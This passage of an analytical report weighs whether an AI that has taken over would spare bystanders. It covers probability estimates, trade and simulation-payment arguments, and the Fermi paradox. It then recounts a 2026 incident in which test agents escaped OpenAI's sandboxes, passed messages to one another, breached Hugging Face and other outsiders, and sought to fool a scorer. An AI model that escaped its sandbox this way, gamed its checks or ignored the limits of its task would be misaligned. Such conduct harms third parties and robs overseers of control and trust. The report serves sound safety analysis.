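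Soares thinks making a very capable AI care about people even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it the right goals. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something rather like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation, which he doesn't count as survival. For example, an AI that picked up a faint liking for friendly conversations during training might be better satisfied by software that produces them endlessly than by eight billion people who are often unavailable or unfriendly.

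I think Christiano is right that very small preferences are hard to rule out. A mind with thousands of preferences could easily have one that concerns people. But it would keep people alive only if it concerned those who already exist and favoured something they would recognise as survival. To protect bystanders, it would also have to be broad. An AI might faintly value its developers, or the users it once worked for, and give no weight to people in a fishing village who have never used a computer. Christiano's examples of human generosity are encouraging because people do extend some concern to strangers and animals, but it is uncertain whether an AI would do the same.

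An AI that cares slightly about people may also not care enough to give them the kind of survival they want. Greenblatt thinks an AI could boil the oceans and destroy the living world while keeping people alive in a shelter. It might instead scan their brains and run them as software, which many people would regard as death. His guesses imply that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, whereas keeping people only as software might take about a trillionth. So an AI that cared only enough to devote a hundred-billionth of its resources to people could keep them as software but not preserve Earth.

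### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt tries to estimate the probabilities. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and every probability in them is a personal judgement. The notes are still useful because they show which judgements matter. He assumes that a takeover has happened, and he counts people as dead if the AIs have turned them into somebody very different against their will. He defines extinction as the takeover leading to the death of every human within 300 years.

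Like Soares, he expects everyone to die if AIs have effectively all power, don't care about people at all and have no outside reason to keep them alive. He thinks the deaths would probably be a by-product of industrial expansion. He disagrees with Soares about how likely those conditions are.

His estimate for industrial expansion starts with the cost of sparing people. He thinks it would probably delay the AIs by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. He then puts the chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent. This includes AIs that care slightly and AIs that expect somebody else to reward them. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive fails to save people, so the chance that one exists and is sufficient is

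0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.70

A small motive to spare people could fail for several reasons. An AI might be so impatient that a month's delay matters a great deal to it. Several AIs might be racing to expand, with none willing to slow down. Or an AI might never get round to helping, just as someone who sincerely prefers not to kill snails can still mow the lawn without checking for them. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are generally bad at pursuing very small goals that have little to do with their other work, though he thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might do better.

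He also gives a 30 per cent chance that the AIs have a much larger motive, of more than one part in a thousand, which would usually overcome these problems. This lowers the chance of failure from 20 per cent to about 15. Some AIs also might not want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people at about 25 per cent, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. On average, he expects about 30 per cent of people to die this way, with half of that coming from cases of extinction and the rest from cases in which some people survive.

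The AIs might also want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, perhaps because training made humans so prominent that the AIs formed odd preferences about them. People could die in the takeover as well, or in failed attempts before it.

| Cause of death | Greenblatt's guess about deaths on a large scale | His guess about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die | 15% |
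| A wish to kill people or change them drastically | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 25% of people die on average | 5% |

If these causes were independent, the chance of avoiding extinction would be 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78 per cent. That leaves a 22 per cent chance of extinction, close to Greenblatt's total of about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he thinks about 35 per cent of people die. This adds roughly 25 percentage points, so about half of all people die on average. Christiano similarly puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at around 50 per cent.

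The total depends heavily on the figure of 85 per cent. One reader of the notes accepted the outline of the argument but thought there was at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the AIs would care about people even slightly. If I replace 85 per cent with 12 per cent and keep the 20 per cent chance that a small motive fails, the AIs would have a sufficient motive to spare people only about 10 per cent of the time. Industrial expansion would then threaten people in about 90 per cent of cases instead of 30 per cent.

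The main reason to doubt that a rogue AI would spare people is that it took over at all. If developers had managed to make it care about people, it probably wouldn't have taken over. The AIs that do take over are therefore mostly those whose training went badly wrong. This is a strong reason to lower anyone's estimate of the chance that such an AI would spare people. But training can fail in one respect and succeed in another. An accountant who embezzles from his firm would usually still call an ambulance for a colleague. I don't think anybody knows what share of AIs that take over would similarly keep some concern for people. Estimates of 12 per cent and 85 per cent both seem defensible, and they imply very different expected numbers of survivors.

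Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreement about these figures should change what people do, because a takeover would deprive humanity of control over its future even if nobody died. Most bystanders would presumably care a great deal whether the chance that everyone dies is 25 per cent or 90 per cent.

### Trading with an AI that has already won

An AI that gives no weight to people might still keep them alive because they are useful. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) makes this argument for an AI that is far stronger than humans and wants something they produce, such as zinc. While governments can still punish theft at a reasonable cost, the AI buys the zinc. Once it is too strong to punish, if people can move to a rival AI's territory, it takes only as much as it can without driving them away.

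The case closest to a completed takeover is one in which people can't punish the AI or leave. Thompson argues that even then, a patient AI would tax people instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything stop producing. Let S be what the AI gets in the first year by seizing everything, s what it gets in each year after that, and T what it could collect in tax every year. With δ as the AI's yearly discount rate, taxing is at least as good as seizing everything if

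T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

Suppose the AI could seize 100 units this year and 10 in every later year, or collect 40 a year in tax. Taxing is better if the AI's discount factor, δ, is above two-thirds. With a δ of 0.9, the taxes are worth 400 to the AI and the seizure 190. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it can keep backup copies and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have proposed designing AIs to care only about the short term as a safety measure, but he warns that this could be dangerous because a powerful AI of that kind would have less reason to refrain from seizing what it could.

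This is a useful correction to the idea that a powerful and selfish AI must destroy everything it can. Many human tyrants have kept their subjects alive for the same reason. But the result assumes that s is smaller than T, meaning the AI collects less each year after ruining people than it would by taxing them. A patient AI therefore has this reason to spare people only while they are more productive than whatever it could put in their place. Suppose the AI could clear people off their land and build automated mines that yield 50 units a year. It would still get 100 in the first year, and then 50 a year instead of 10. Taxing people for 40 a year would then be worse, however patient the AI is.

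Thompson thinks people would be spared because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. A superintelligent AI might be better than people at mining zinc, but it would have more valuable uses for its time, so it would leave the zinc to them. Yudkowsky had objected to this reasoning in his essay two years earlier. In his example, two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both faster. If each country works alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades them for some of Sylvania's hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

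Both countries gain from the trade, but it saves Freedonia only one hour. If Freedonia could take over Sylvania's fields without effort or losses and save two hours that way, it would do better without Sylvania. Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than not trading when both parties continue to exist, but not that a trading partner is worth more than the land and energy it uses. Soares and Yudkowsky both mention horses, which could still pull carts after cars arrived, but whose work was often no longer worth the price of their hay. Soares adds that many of the horses alive today exist because people like them, which brings the question back to whether an AI would care about people.

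Thompson then considers an AI with only one chance to take from people. He argues that people could produce just enough to live on, leaving little to steal, so the AI would have to pay them in advance if it wanted more. An AI can't steal zinc that nobody has refined, but one with its own machines could take the mine, because the ore is in the ground whether or not anyone mines it.

He deals only briefly with an AI that doesn't need human production. He suggests that such an AI would have little reason to steal but might harm people through pollution or other side effects, and that people could perhaps bribe it to stop. It is hard to see what they could offer, since by assumption the AI doesn't need their goods or their work. They might have something rare that it wanted, such as information about human biology, but it could probably record that and then have no further use for them.

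Trade would also protect people unevenly. An AI that keeps people alive because they mine zinc has a reason to feed miners and perhaps to train their children. It has no reason to feed a retired teacher or a village with nothing to sell. Thompson says that if the AI enslaved people, its self-interest would protect them from gratuitous cruelty, because torture reduces output. He may well be right about productive slaves. But bystanders hope the AI will ignore them, and this argument gives it no reason to keep alive the people it ignores.

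### Payment from outside

A strictly indifferent AI could also spare people because somebody else would pay it to. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store records of human brains in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy them. The aliens might then bring the people back in some form. Most people would still call this death, since the AI would have destroyed the original bodies first.

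Matolcsi has a more ambitious proposal. Suppose humanity builds a superintelligent AI that shares its values, and eventually controls a large part of the universe. Humanity could then run many convincing simulations of civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. Whenever an AI took over in a simulation, the people running it would check whether the AI left the simulated humans alone and committed never to harm them. If it did, they would reward it with ten real planets. If it didn't, it could expect at most a server to run on.

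An AI that takes over in reality would then have to consider whether it was in one of these simulations. Let q be the probability it gives to that. If sparing people means giving up one planet in reality and gaining ten in a simulation, the AI should spare them if

10q > 1 − q

which is true if q is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. This could work on an AI that gives human survival no weight and wants only paperclips. It also requires nobody in the future to contact the past. Some people call an arrangement like this acausal trade, because the two sides benefit each other without ever communicating.

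If the AI cares about delay, the people running the simulations would have to offer it more than one planet to spare humanity. Matolcsi estimates that if alien civilisations are expanding towards us, a year's delay could reduce what the AI could reach by as much as one part in a hundred million. The offer would have to exceed that loss. He thinks enough people would contribute, because they would be helping to save people like their own friends and families.

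According to Matolcsi, Soares had three objections to proposals of this kind:

- Humanity's chance of success might be so low that an AI could ignore it.
- The successful humans wouldn't know what the AI in another world wanted.
- They might prefer to spend their resources on something else.

Matolcsi answers the first objection by saying that humanity could make up for a low chance of success by running more simulations, unless the chance was extremely low. His answer to the second is good, because people running a simulation can observe what the AI inside it wants. His answer to the third is reasonable too, since a small minority could pay for the whole scheme.

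I think the most serious difficulty, which Matolcsi himself lists, is that there could be many possible simulators with different wishes. One might reward an AI for sparing people, another for using resources efficiently and a third for doing something nobody has thought of. An AI that couldn't tell which was most likely might ignore them all. Matolcsi thinks friendly descendants of humanity would stand out as the likeliest simulators of a world like this one, and perhaps they would. But an AI would also need to take the argument seriously and commit before it became clever enough to find out whether its world was real. Each of these steps is possible, but relying on all of them would be unwise.

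Even if the scheme worked, it would protect some people better than others. Matolcsi would reduce the payment in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over, but would still give it two planets for leaving some free human population alive. An AI that might win the whole universe would accept that deduction if killing many people improved its chances. In Matolcsi's example, the AI probably wouldn't drop nuclear weapons on Papua New Guinea for no reason, but the payment wouldn't stop it from attacking the United States if that helped it win. People in Papua New Guinea would be safer because killing them would reduce the AI's reward and gain it nothing. That would change if the AI urgently needed something on their island.

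## Whether a machine that destroyed its makers would stay away from other civilisations

If a machine somewhere in the galaxy had destroyed its makers, humanity would be a more distant bystander than people in Papua New Guinea, who would share a planet with a rogue AI. We would be more like the geth's neighbours in *Mass Effect*, who lived around other stars and whom the geth left alone for generations. Nobody has ever observed such a machine, so the main evidence about how it would behave is that the sky seems to contain no one.

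In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where everybody was, meaning intelligent life from elsewhere. The galaxy is so old and has so many stars that, even if such life were rare, some of it should have had time to reach Earth or become visible from here, yet none has been seen. This is known as the Fermi paradox. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from a suitable star system, through single cells and tool-using animals, to the colonisation of space, and infers that at least one of them must be extremely improbable. The Great Filter is whatever stops nearly all dead matter from completing these steps. Humanity has been very lucky if most of the filter is in its past, but if most of it is still ahead, something will probably stop humanity too.

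### AI as the filter

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Garrett (2024) proposes that AI is the reason such civilisations are rare. AI advances much faster than space travel, so a civilisation is likely to build a superintelligence while it still lives on one planet. The superintelligence might see living things as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and could wipe them out with an engineered virus. Even before then, AI in weapons systems could set off a nuclear war.

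Garrett tests the idea with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy that are sending out radio signals, N. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by several fractions, such as the share of suitable planets where life appears, and by the average time a civilisation keeps transmitting, L. With optimistic values for everything except L, he gets

N ≈ 0.01 × L

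If AI ends civilisations after 100 to 200 years of transmitting, only one or two exist in the galaxy at any time, which fits the fact that searches have found none so far.

This argument works only if the machine also becomes undetectable. If machines stayed detectable for a million years after killing their makers, the same formula would give 10,000 detectable machines. Garrett accepts that a machine civilisation would be well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy. His conclusion refers to disasters that end both the living and machine civilisations. A nuclear war might do that, but a biological virus would leave the machine running.

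### Machines that outlive their makers

The online essay *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") develops this objection. It starts from Hanson's remark that the disaster ahead can't be an unfriendly superintelligence, because that should be visible. An AI that kills its makers and then expands is itself an example of the expanding, lasting life that nobody sees. So the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should think it consists of expanding AIs. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) similarly argues that a filter can't explain the silence if it strikes only after a civilisation has developed self-replicating probes.

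The objection assumes that the machine would want to expand. An open-ended goal would give it a reason to, and expansion might take very little effort. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) calculates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light needs about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. A square kilometre of solar collectors in space could gather that much energy in several hours. At that speed, a probe could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, or a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

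Hanson also draws on evolution, arguing that life on Earth has spread into every niche it could and that a few adventurous members of a species are enough to settle a new one. This is less convincing for a single AI that has eliminated everyone else, because it has no members to break away, so whether it leaves home depends on its goal.

Hanson's argument about hostile probes is more relevant to bystanders. He sees no reason why probes sent to hunt down other life wouldn't also colonise the systems they visited, if that was easy. Colonising would produce more probes and deny resources to competitors. So a machine with only one enemy might still occupy many systems where that enemy had never been.

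### How common expanding civilisations might be

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, try to estimate how many expanding civilisations there are. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it spreads in every direction at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and stops only where it meets another. Civilisations like ours can't arise independently inside that space. The model has three parameters and doesn't specify whether the colonists are living things or machines that killed their makers.

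The first describes how the chance of advanced life grows with time. If life must pass through n very difficult steps, its chance of completing them all within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, doubling the available time multiplies the chance by 64. This makes humanity look surprisingly early, because many stars will last far longer than the Sun and most advanced life should appear around them later. Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that once grabby civilisations have filled the universe, no new civilisation can appear in empty space, so any that does must have arisen early.

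The second parameter is how often grabby civilisations begin. Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity has some chance of starting one within about ten million years, and they treat today's date as typical of when such civilisations begin. The third is how fast they expand. If they expanded slowly, many of their territories would look larger in the sky than the full moon. Since nobody sees any, Hanson and colleagues infer that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

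From these inputs, they estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity's descendants expand too, they could meet one of these civilisations in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If they stay at home, the wait would be about twice as long, because only one side would be travelling.

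These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Nobody has detected any of the territory that supposedly fills nearly half the universe, and Hanson and colleagues describe their model as plausibly over-simplified. If advanced life can't arise around small, long-lived stars, humanity is much less early and there is less need for a deadline. Still, the model shows that civilisations could be filling the universe even though we see none.

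### Other reasons for an empty sky

The silence fits at least four explanations, which have very different implications for bystanders.

| Explanation | Other civilisations | Inhabitants of the machine's own planet |
|---|---|---|
| Machines stay at home | Safe | Could all be dead |
| Machines perish with their makers | Safe | Probably all dead |
| Civilisations are scarce | Unknown | Unknown |
| Machines expand at nearly the speed of light | In danger, with little warning | Could all be dead |

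The first is closest to the geth. Ivliev reports the astrophysicist Sergey Popov's argument that civilisations may hand their largest decisions to AI, which could see no point in expansion if the motives were prestige and romance. An AI might also be content to stimulate its own reward signal, which it could do with the resources of one solar system. Ivliev replies that a rational machine would still want to spread as insurance against local disasters, though it might use small probes that are hard to detect.

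A general tendency to stay at home would not be enough to explain the silence. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) point out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that a mechanism that removes 99 per cent of civilisations does little to resolve the paradox. If 10,000 machines had destroyed their makers and 99 per cent of them stayed put, 100 would still have spread.

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that machines will remain tools and stop working once their makers die out. Dougan is referring to extinction through falling populations, but a rogue AI could also stop working if it killed everyone before it could run its own power stations. Dougan also infers that machines will not become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. This doesn't follow, because a machine could launch probes without being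 conscious, or be conscious and stay where it was built.

The scarcity of civilisations can be explained without any theory about machines. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with an invented galaxy of 100 billion stars, where nine conditions must all hold for intelligent life to arise at a star. If each has a probability of exactly 0.1, the galaxy should contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If each probability is instead unknown and could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the average is still 0.1, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21 per cent, because a few very low values are enough to make intelligent life extremely rare. When they apply this approach to real scientific uncertainty and account for the lack of any sign of other civilisations, they put the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy at between 53 and 99.6 per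 cent, depending on how they interpret that silence.

### Why hardly anyone would see a fast machine coming

The fourth explanation involves an observer selection effect, which arises when the process that produces observers also affects what they are likely to see. A traveller who hears only from villages that raiders haven't reached will hear of no attacks, however brutal the raiders are. Similarly, a civilisation can see an empty sky only if nobody has overrun it yet.

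Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, give formulas for this. Let A be the expected number of expanding civilisations that began close enough, and long enough ago, for their light to have reached Earth. Let v be their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. An expanding civilisation fills a fraction v³ of the volume that its light has filled, so

Expected number visible = A(1 − v³)

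Share of space still unoccupied = e^(−Av³)

If A is 1, the formulas give the following results.

| Speed of expansion | Space still unoccupied | Chance of an empty sky for someone in unoccupied space | Chance that a random place is unoccupied and has an empty sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of lightspeed | 99.9% | 37% | 37% |
| 50% of lightspeed | 88% | 42% | 37% |
| 90% of lightspeed | 48% | 76% | 37% |
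| 99% of lightspeed | 38% | 97% | 37% |

In the bottom row, machines have overrun most of the universe, but nearly everyone left sees no sign of them. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson, 2018) also finds that an observer may see no civilisations even when they have filled a substantial part of the universe.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that machines never leave home and that they expand as in the bottom row. Survivors would be certain to see an empty sky in the first case and 97 per cent likely to see one in the second. Seeing an empty sky should therefore raise this person's confidence that machines stay at home from 50 per cent to only about 51.

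One participant in the discussion below *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* objects that the colonisation of Earth would have ruled out our present observations just as surely as a visible wave of colonisation would. On this view, humanity's survival is also evidence, so the last column applies. Confidence that machines stay at home would then rise to 73 per cent, whatever speed of expansion is assumed under the alternative. Philosophers disagree about how to treat evidence that any observer would have to have, so the same sky could raise confidence by one percentage point or by 23. If civilisations are scarce, it barely raises confidence on either view. With A at 0.01, confidence stays at about 50 per cent even when survival counts as evidence.

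Olson and Ord adopt the self-indication assumption, which favours possible worlds with more observers in our position, and start out extremely uncertain about how common civilisations are. Under these assumptions, people should lower their estimate of the chance that a civilisation like ours goes on to expand, because a universe with less expansion leaves more room for civilisations like ours. They should lower it before anyone searches the sky, and finding the sky empty doesn't change it further. A lower chance of expansion isn't very reassuring, since one reason for it could be that AIs often destroy their makers and then break down.

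### What the silence implies about an AI built on Earth

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that if AI catastrophes were normal, we should see their effects elsewhere in the universe. Since we don't, either humanity is unusual or progress in AI will peter out before the worst happens. Only the second possibility is reassuring, and the lack of visible effects does little to support it. When Sandberg and colleagues update their estimates to account for the absence of any sign of other civilisations, the median estimate of how often life arises falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median estimate of how long civilisations last falls by a factor of two at most. The absence of signs is therefore mostly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon die out.

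Even proof that machines never leave their home stars would not show that bystanders on Earth would be safe. Garrett describes a superintelligence that eliminates its parent civilisation, which includes everyone on the planet as well as the laboratory that built the machine. From another star, a machine that had killed only its programmers would look much the same as one that had killed everybody and then stayed at home. An AI with no reason to travel to other stars could still have a use for a power station in the next country.

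## What AI agents have done to organisations outside their task

Since the summer of 2026, there has been direct evidence of how AI agents treat bystanders, though these agents are much weaker than the rogue AI this report considers. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, running code and using software tools over many steps. In several tests of hacking skill, agents broke into organisations that had no part in the test. Nobody had told them to, so they were rogue AIs in a small way, and the organisations were bystanders.

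These cases are a good test of the bystander argument because the tasks were so narrow. A typical agent only had to break into one program. If outsiders were safe from any agent whose goal doesn't involve them, they should have been safe from these agents.

### A test with impossible tasks

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that OpenAI was using in July 2026 to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent receives a description of a software weakness and must use it to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the agent got in. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct access to the internet, though they could install software from a package store inside OpenAI. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

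Two detailed accounts of what happened came out on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI going through the agents' messages and reasoning.

As written, the tasks had all the limits that can make a goal narrow. Each concerned one program, required only one flag, and gave the agent a fixed budget of computation. The instructions also told the agent to use only the weakness described and warned that it would fail if it got the flag another way. But most of the agents that caused trouble seem to have wanted only a passing score, and they treated the rule about which weakness to use as something to get around.

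Some tasks were also unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym estimates that in 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks, the weakness doesn't let anyone in. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent. An agent that couldn't pass honestly could give up or look for another way to pass.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also available to the public.

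### How the agents reached Hugging Face

Agents had been looking for ways out of OpenAI's sandboxes for two months by then. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet by attacking the package store, and failed. Four days later, another agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note in the store asking any other agent to upload the file. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet.

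OpenAI had several chances to stop this. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the store. Engineers then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the store, and they took it offline and closed the gaps they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. Axios ran the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

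On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task worked out a new way to leave messages in the replacement store. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, according to METR, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package store. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had left exposed online, and shared them with the others. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that tricked Hugging Face's servers into revealing other files. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. By the afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's servers, and in under 13 hours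 they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level control of several groups of machines.

About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, collected passwords and keys for other systems, copied private data and downloaded four private collections of source code. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and METR couldn't establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

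Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI got in touch, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. It connected the attack with its agents only on 20 July, after an unrelated alert, and told Hugging Face that day.

Hugging Face wasn't the only outsider.

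| Outsider | What the agents used it for | Effect, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Looking for information about the test | Loss of control over some servers; copying of private code and data |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company | A base for running code and reaching the internet | Agents took over the customer's rented environment, but not Modal's own platform |
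| A user of a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1 | Storing credentials and files for the attack | Use of the account, with no evidence of wider damage |

The last two mattered to the agents only because they were useful and badly defended. One had put an application online that anyone could use without logging in, and the other's credentials were already public. Even a small customer with no connection to OpenAI was useful, because it had a working computer and an internet connection.

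### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI describes the attack as cheating. Developers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without doing what the task was meant to measure. In OpenAI's account, the agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks and went to find them.

METR agrees that the agents were cheating but found a different main motive. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal answers. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

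METR used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Most gave more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
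| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough because METR's researchers had no time to check the classifications in detail, and because GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, did much of the reading. The researchers also say the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, so the disagreement with OpenAI is partly about emphasis.

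Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a bystander, to learn how to evade a check on how they had obtained their flags. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already calculated. They also had no good reason to think Hugging Face could help. Some thought its servers might be connected to the programs they had to break into, but they found no sign of this, and METR couldn't discover why they had believed it.

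The agents seem to have behaved like the indifferent attacker that strikes buildings where its enemy probably isn't. Searching another server took little effort, and the agents gave little or no weight to the harm to Hugging Face, so a small chance of finding something useful was enough reason to search. Having nothing the AI needs doesn't protect a company in that position, because the AI may only find that out by searching.

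Hugging Face lost control of its servers and private data to agents that were not hostile to it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's own account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. That is probably why the damage wasn't worse.

### Agents that had doubts

The agents generally understood that Hugging Face was off limits, and METR found none that concluded the attack on it was an intended part of the task. One agent noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server. Another admitted it was going beyond its intended scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

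A few agents behaved better. One recognised that another agent was doing something malicious and decided not to get involved. A second had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It did neither, partly on ethical grounds, but kept using credentials it had no right to use. A third found that it could send email from the computer it had taken over, and considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It asked for consent on the message board, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person.

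The agents' behaviour looks a little like slight care. They gave up some harmful actions when doing so barely affected their chances of success, but their scruples seldom hindered the attack itself. It is also unclear whether they cared about Hugging Face at all, since several of their reasons for holding back were about what the task included. An agent that respects the limits of its task may be as good for a bystander as one that cares, but only as long as it keeps respecting those limits after the task turns out to be impossible.

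METR searched about 1,300 records of agents' work and found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which it did so. One agent considered reporting some exposed credentials and decided that this wasn't its job.

### Whether the agents wanted power

Of the 100 agents, 66 sought infrastructure or credentials, which looks like instrumental convergence. Internet access, storage and computing power were useful for nearly every way of cheating, so agents with different tasks all had a reason to collect them. Agents also turned to the message board mainly when the permitted route failed. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. A mere habit of breaking into things would not obviously produce such a large difference, though unsolved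 tasks also kept agents working longer, giving them more time to find the board.

However, there is little sign that the agents wanted power beyond what might help with the test. None of the motives METR lists involves keeping Hugging Face's machines afterwards. When the company revoked their access, one agent assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait, while another told the board that this line of work was dead. An agent that wanted to keep its access would presumably have tried harder to regain it. The case is therefore poor evidence that these agents aimed to take over or build up lasting resources.

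It is also poor evidence that a more capable agent wouldn't. The runs lasted days, which left little time for long plans, and METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

More surprisingly, some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their run or ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the others. One agent agreed to try something that might crash it beyond recovery and was never heard from again. Others wrote up their findings for a successor as their budgets ran out. This is evidence against a simple urge to survive, but it is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, in which survival matters only as a means to a goal. If a hundred near-copies are working towards the same result, an agent can advance the goal even if its own run ends.

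Later agents could also use what earlier ones had gathered. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's package store and used it to regain administrator control. They then took over much more of OpenAI's own systems. The same could happen to an outside organisation if later agents found keys stolen from it.

### How much the test was to blame

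OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. It also found that training had encouraged the behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took control of the underlying system, changed the time and received its reward. Agents probed systems outside their task more often over the course of one training run that contributed to the research model.

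The test conditions differed from those of a public product. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software setup that its customers use, the tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. These results are preliminary and come from the company whose agents were responsible, but they give good reason not to assume that every chatbot would behave as these agents did.

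The safeguards on a finished product are less comforting for an outsider. Hugging Face couldn't choose which version of the model attacked it, and developers will keep turning safeguards off to measure dangerous abilities. The safeguards that protect bystanders may therefore be missing when developers know least about what a new model will do.

Most agents took no part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, but only about 1,200 joined the message board, and many of the others may never have found it. Among the agents active on the board before the attack gathered pace, however, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

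A low rate of bad behaviour is also weaker protection when there are so many agents. Suppose each of N agents has a small, independent chance p of finding a way into an outside company. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking in, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents succeeds is about 86 per cent. When agents share what they find, one success can let in hundreds of others, as it did at Hugging Face. A company could therefore be at risk even if the typical agent were quite harmless.

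### When the internet was already open

The agents at OpenAI had to break out before they could harm anyone, but agents in other tests did not. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure in July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. A configuration mistake had left another company's testing environment connected to the internet.

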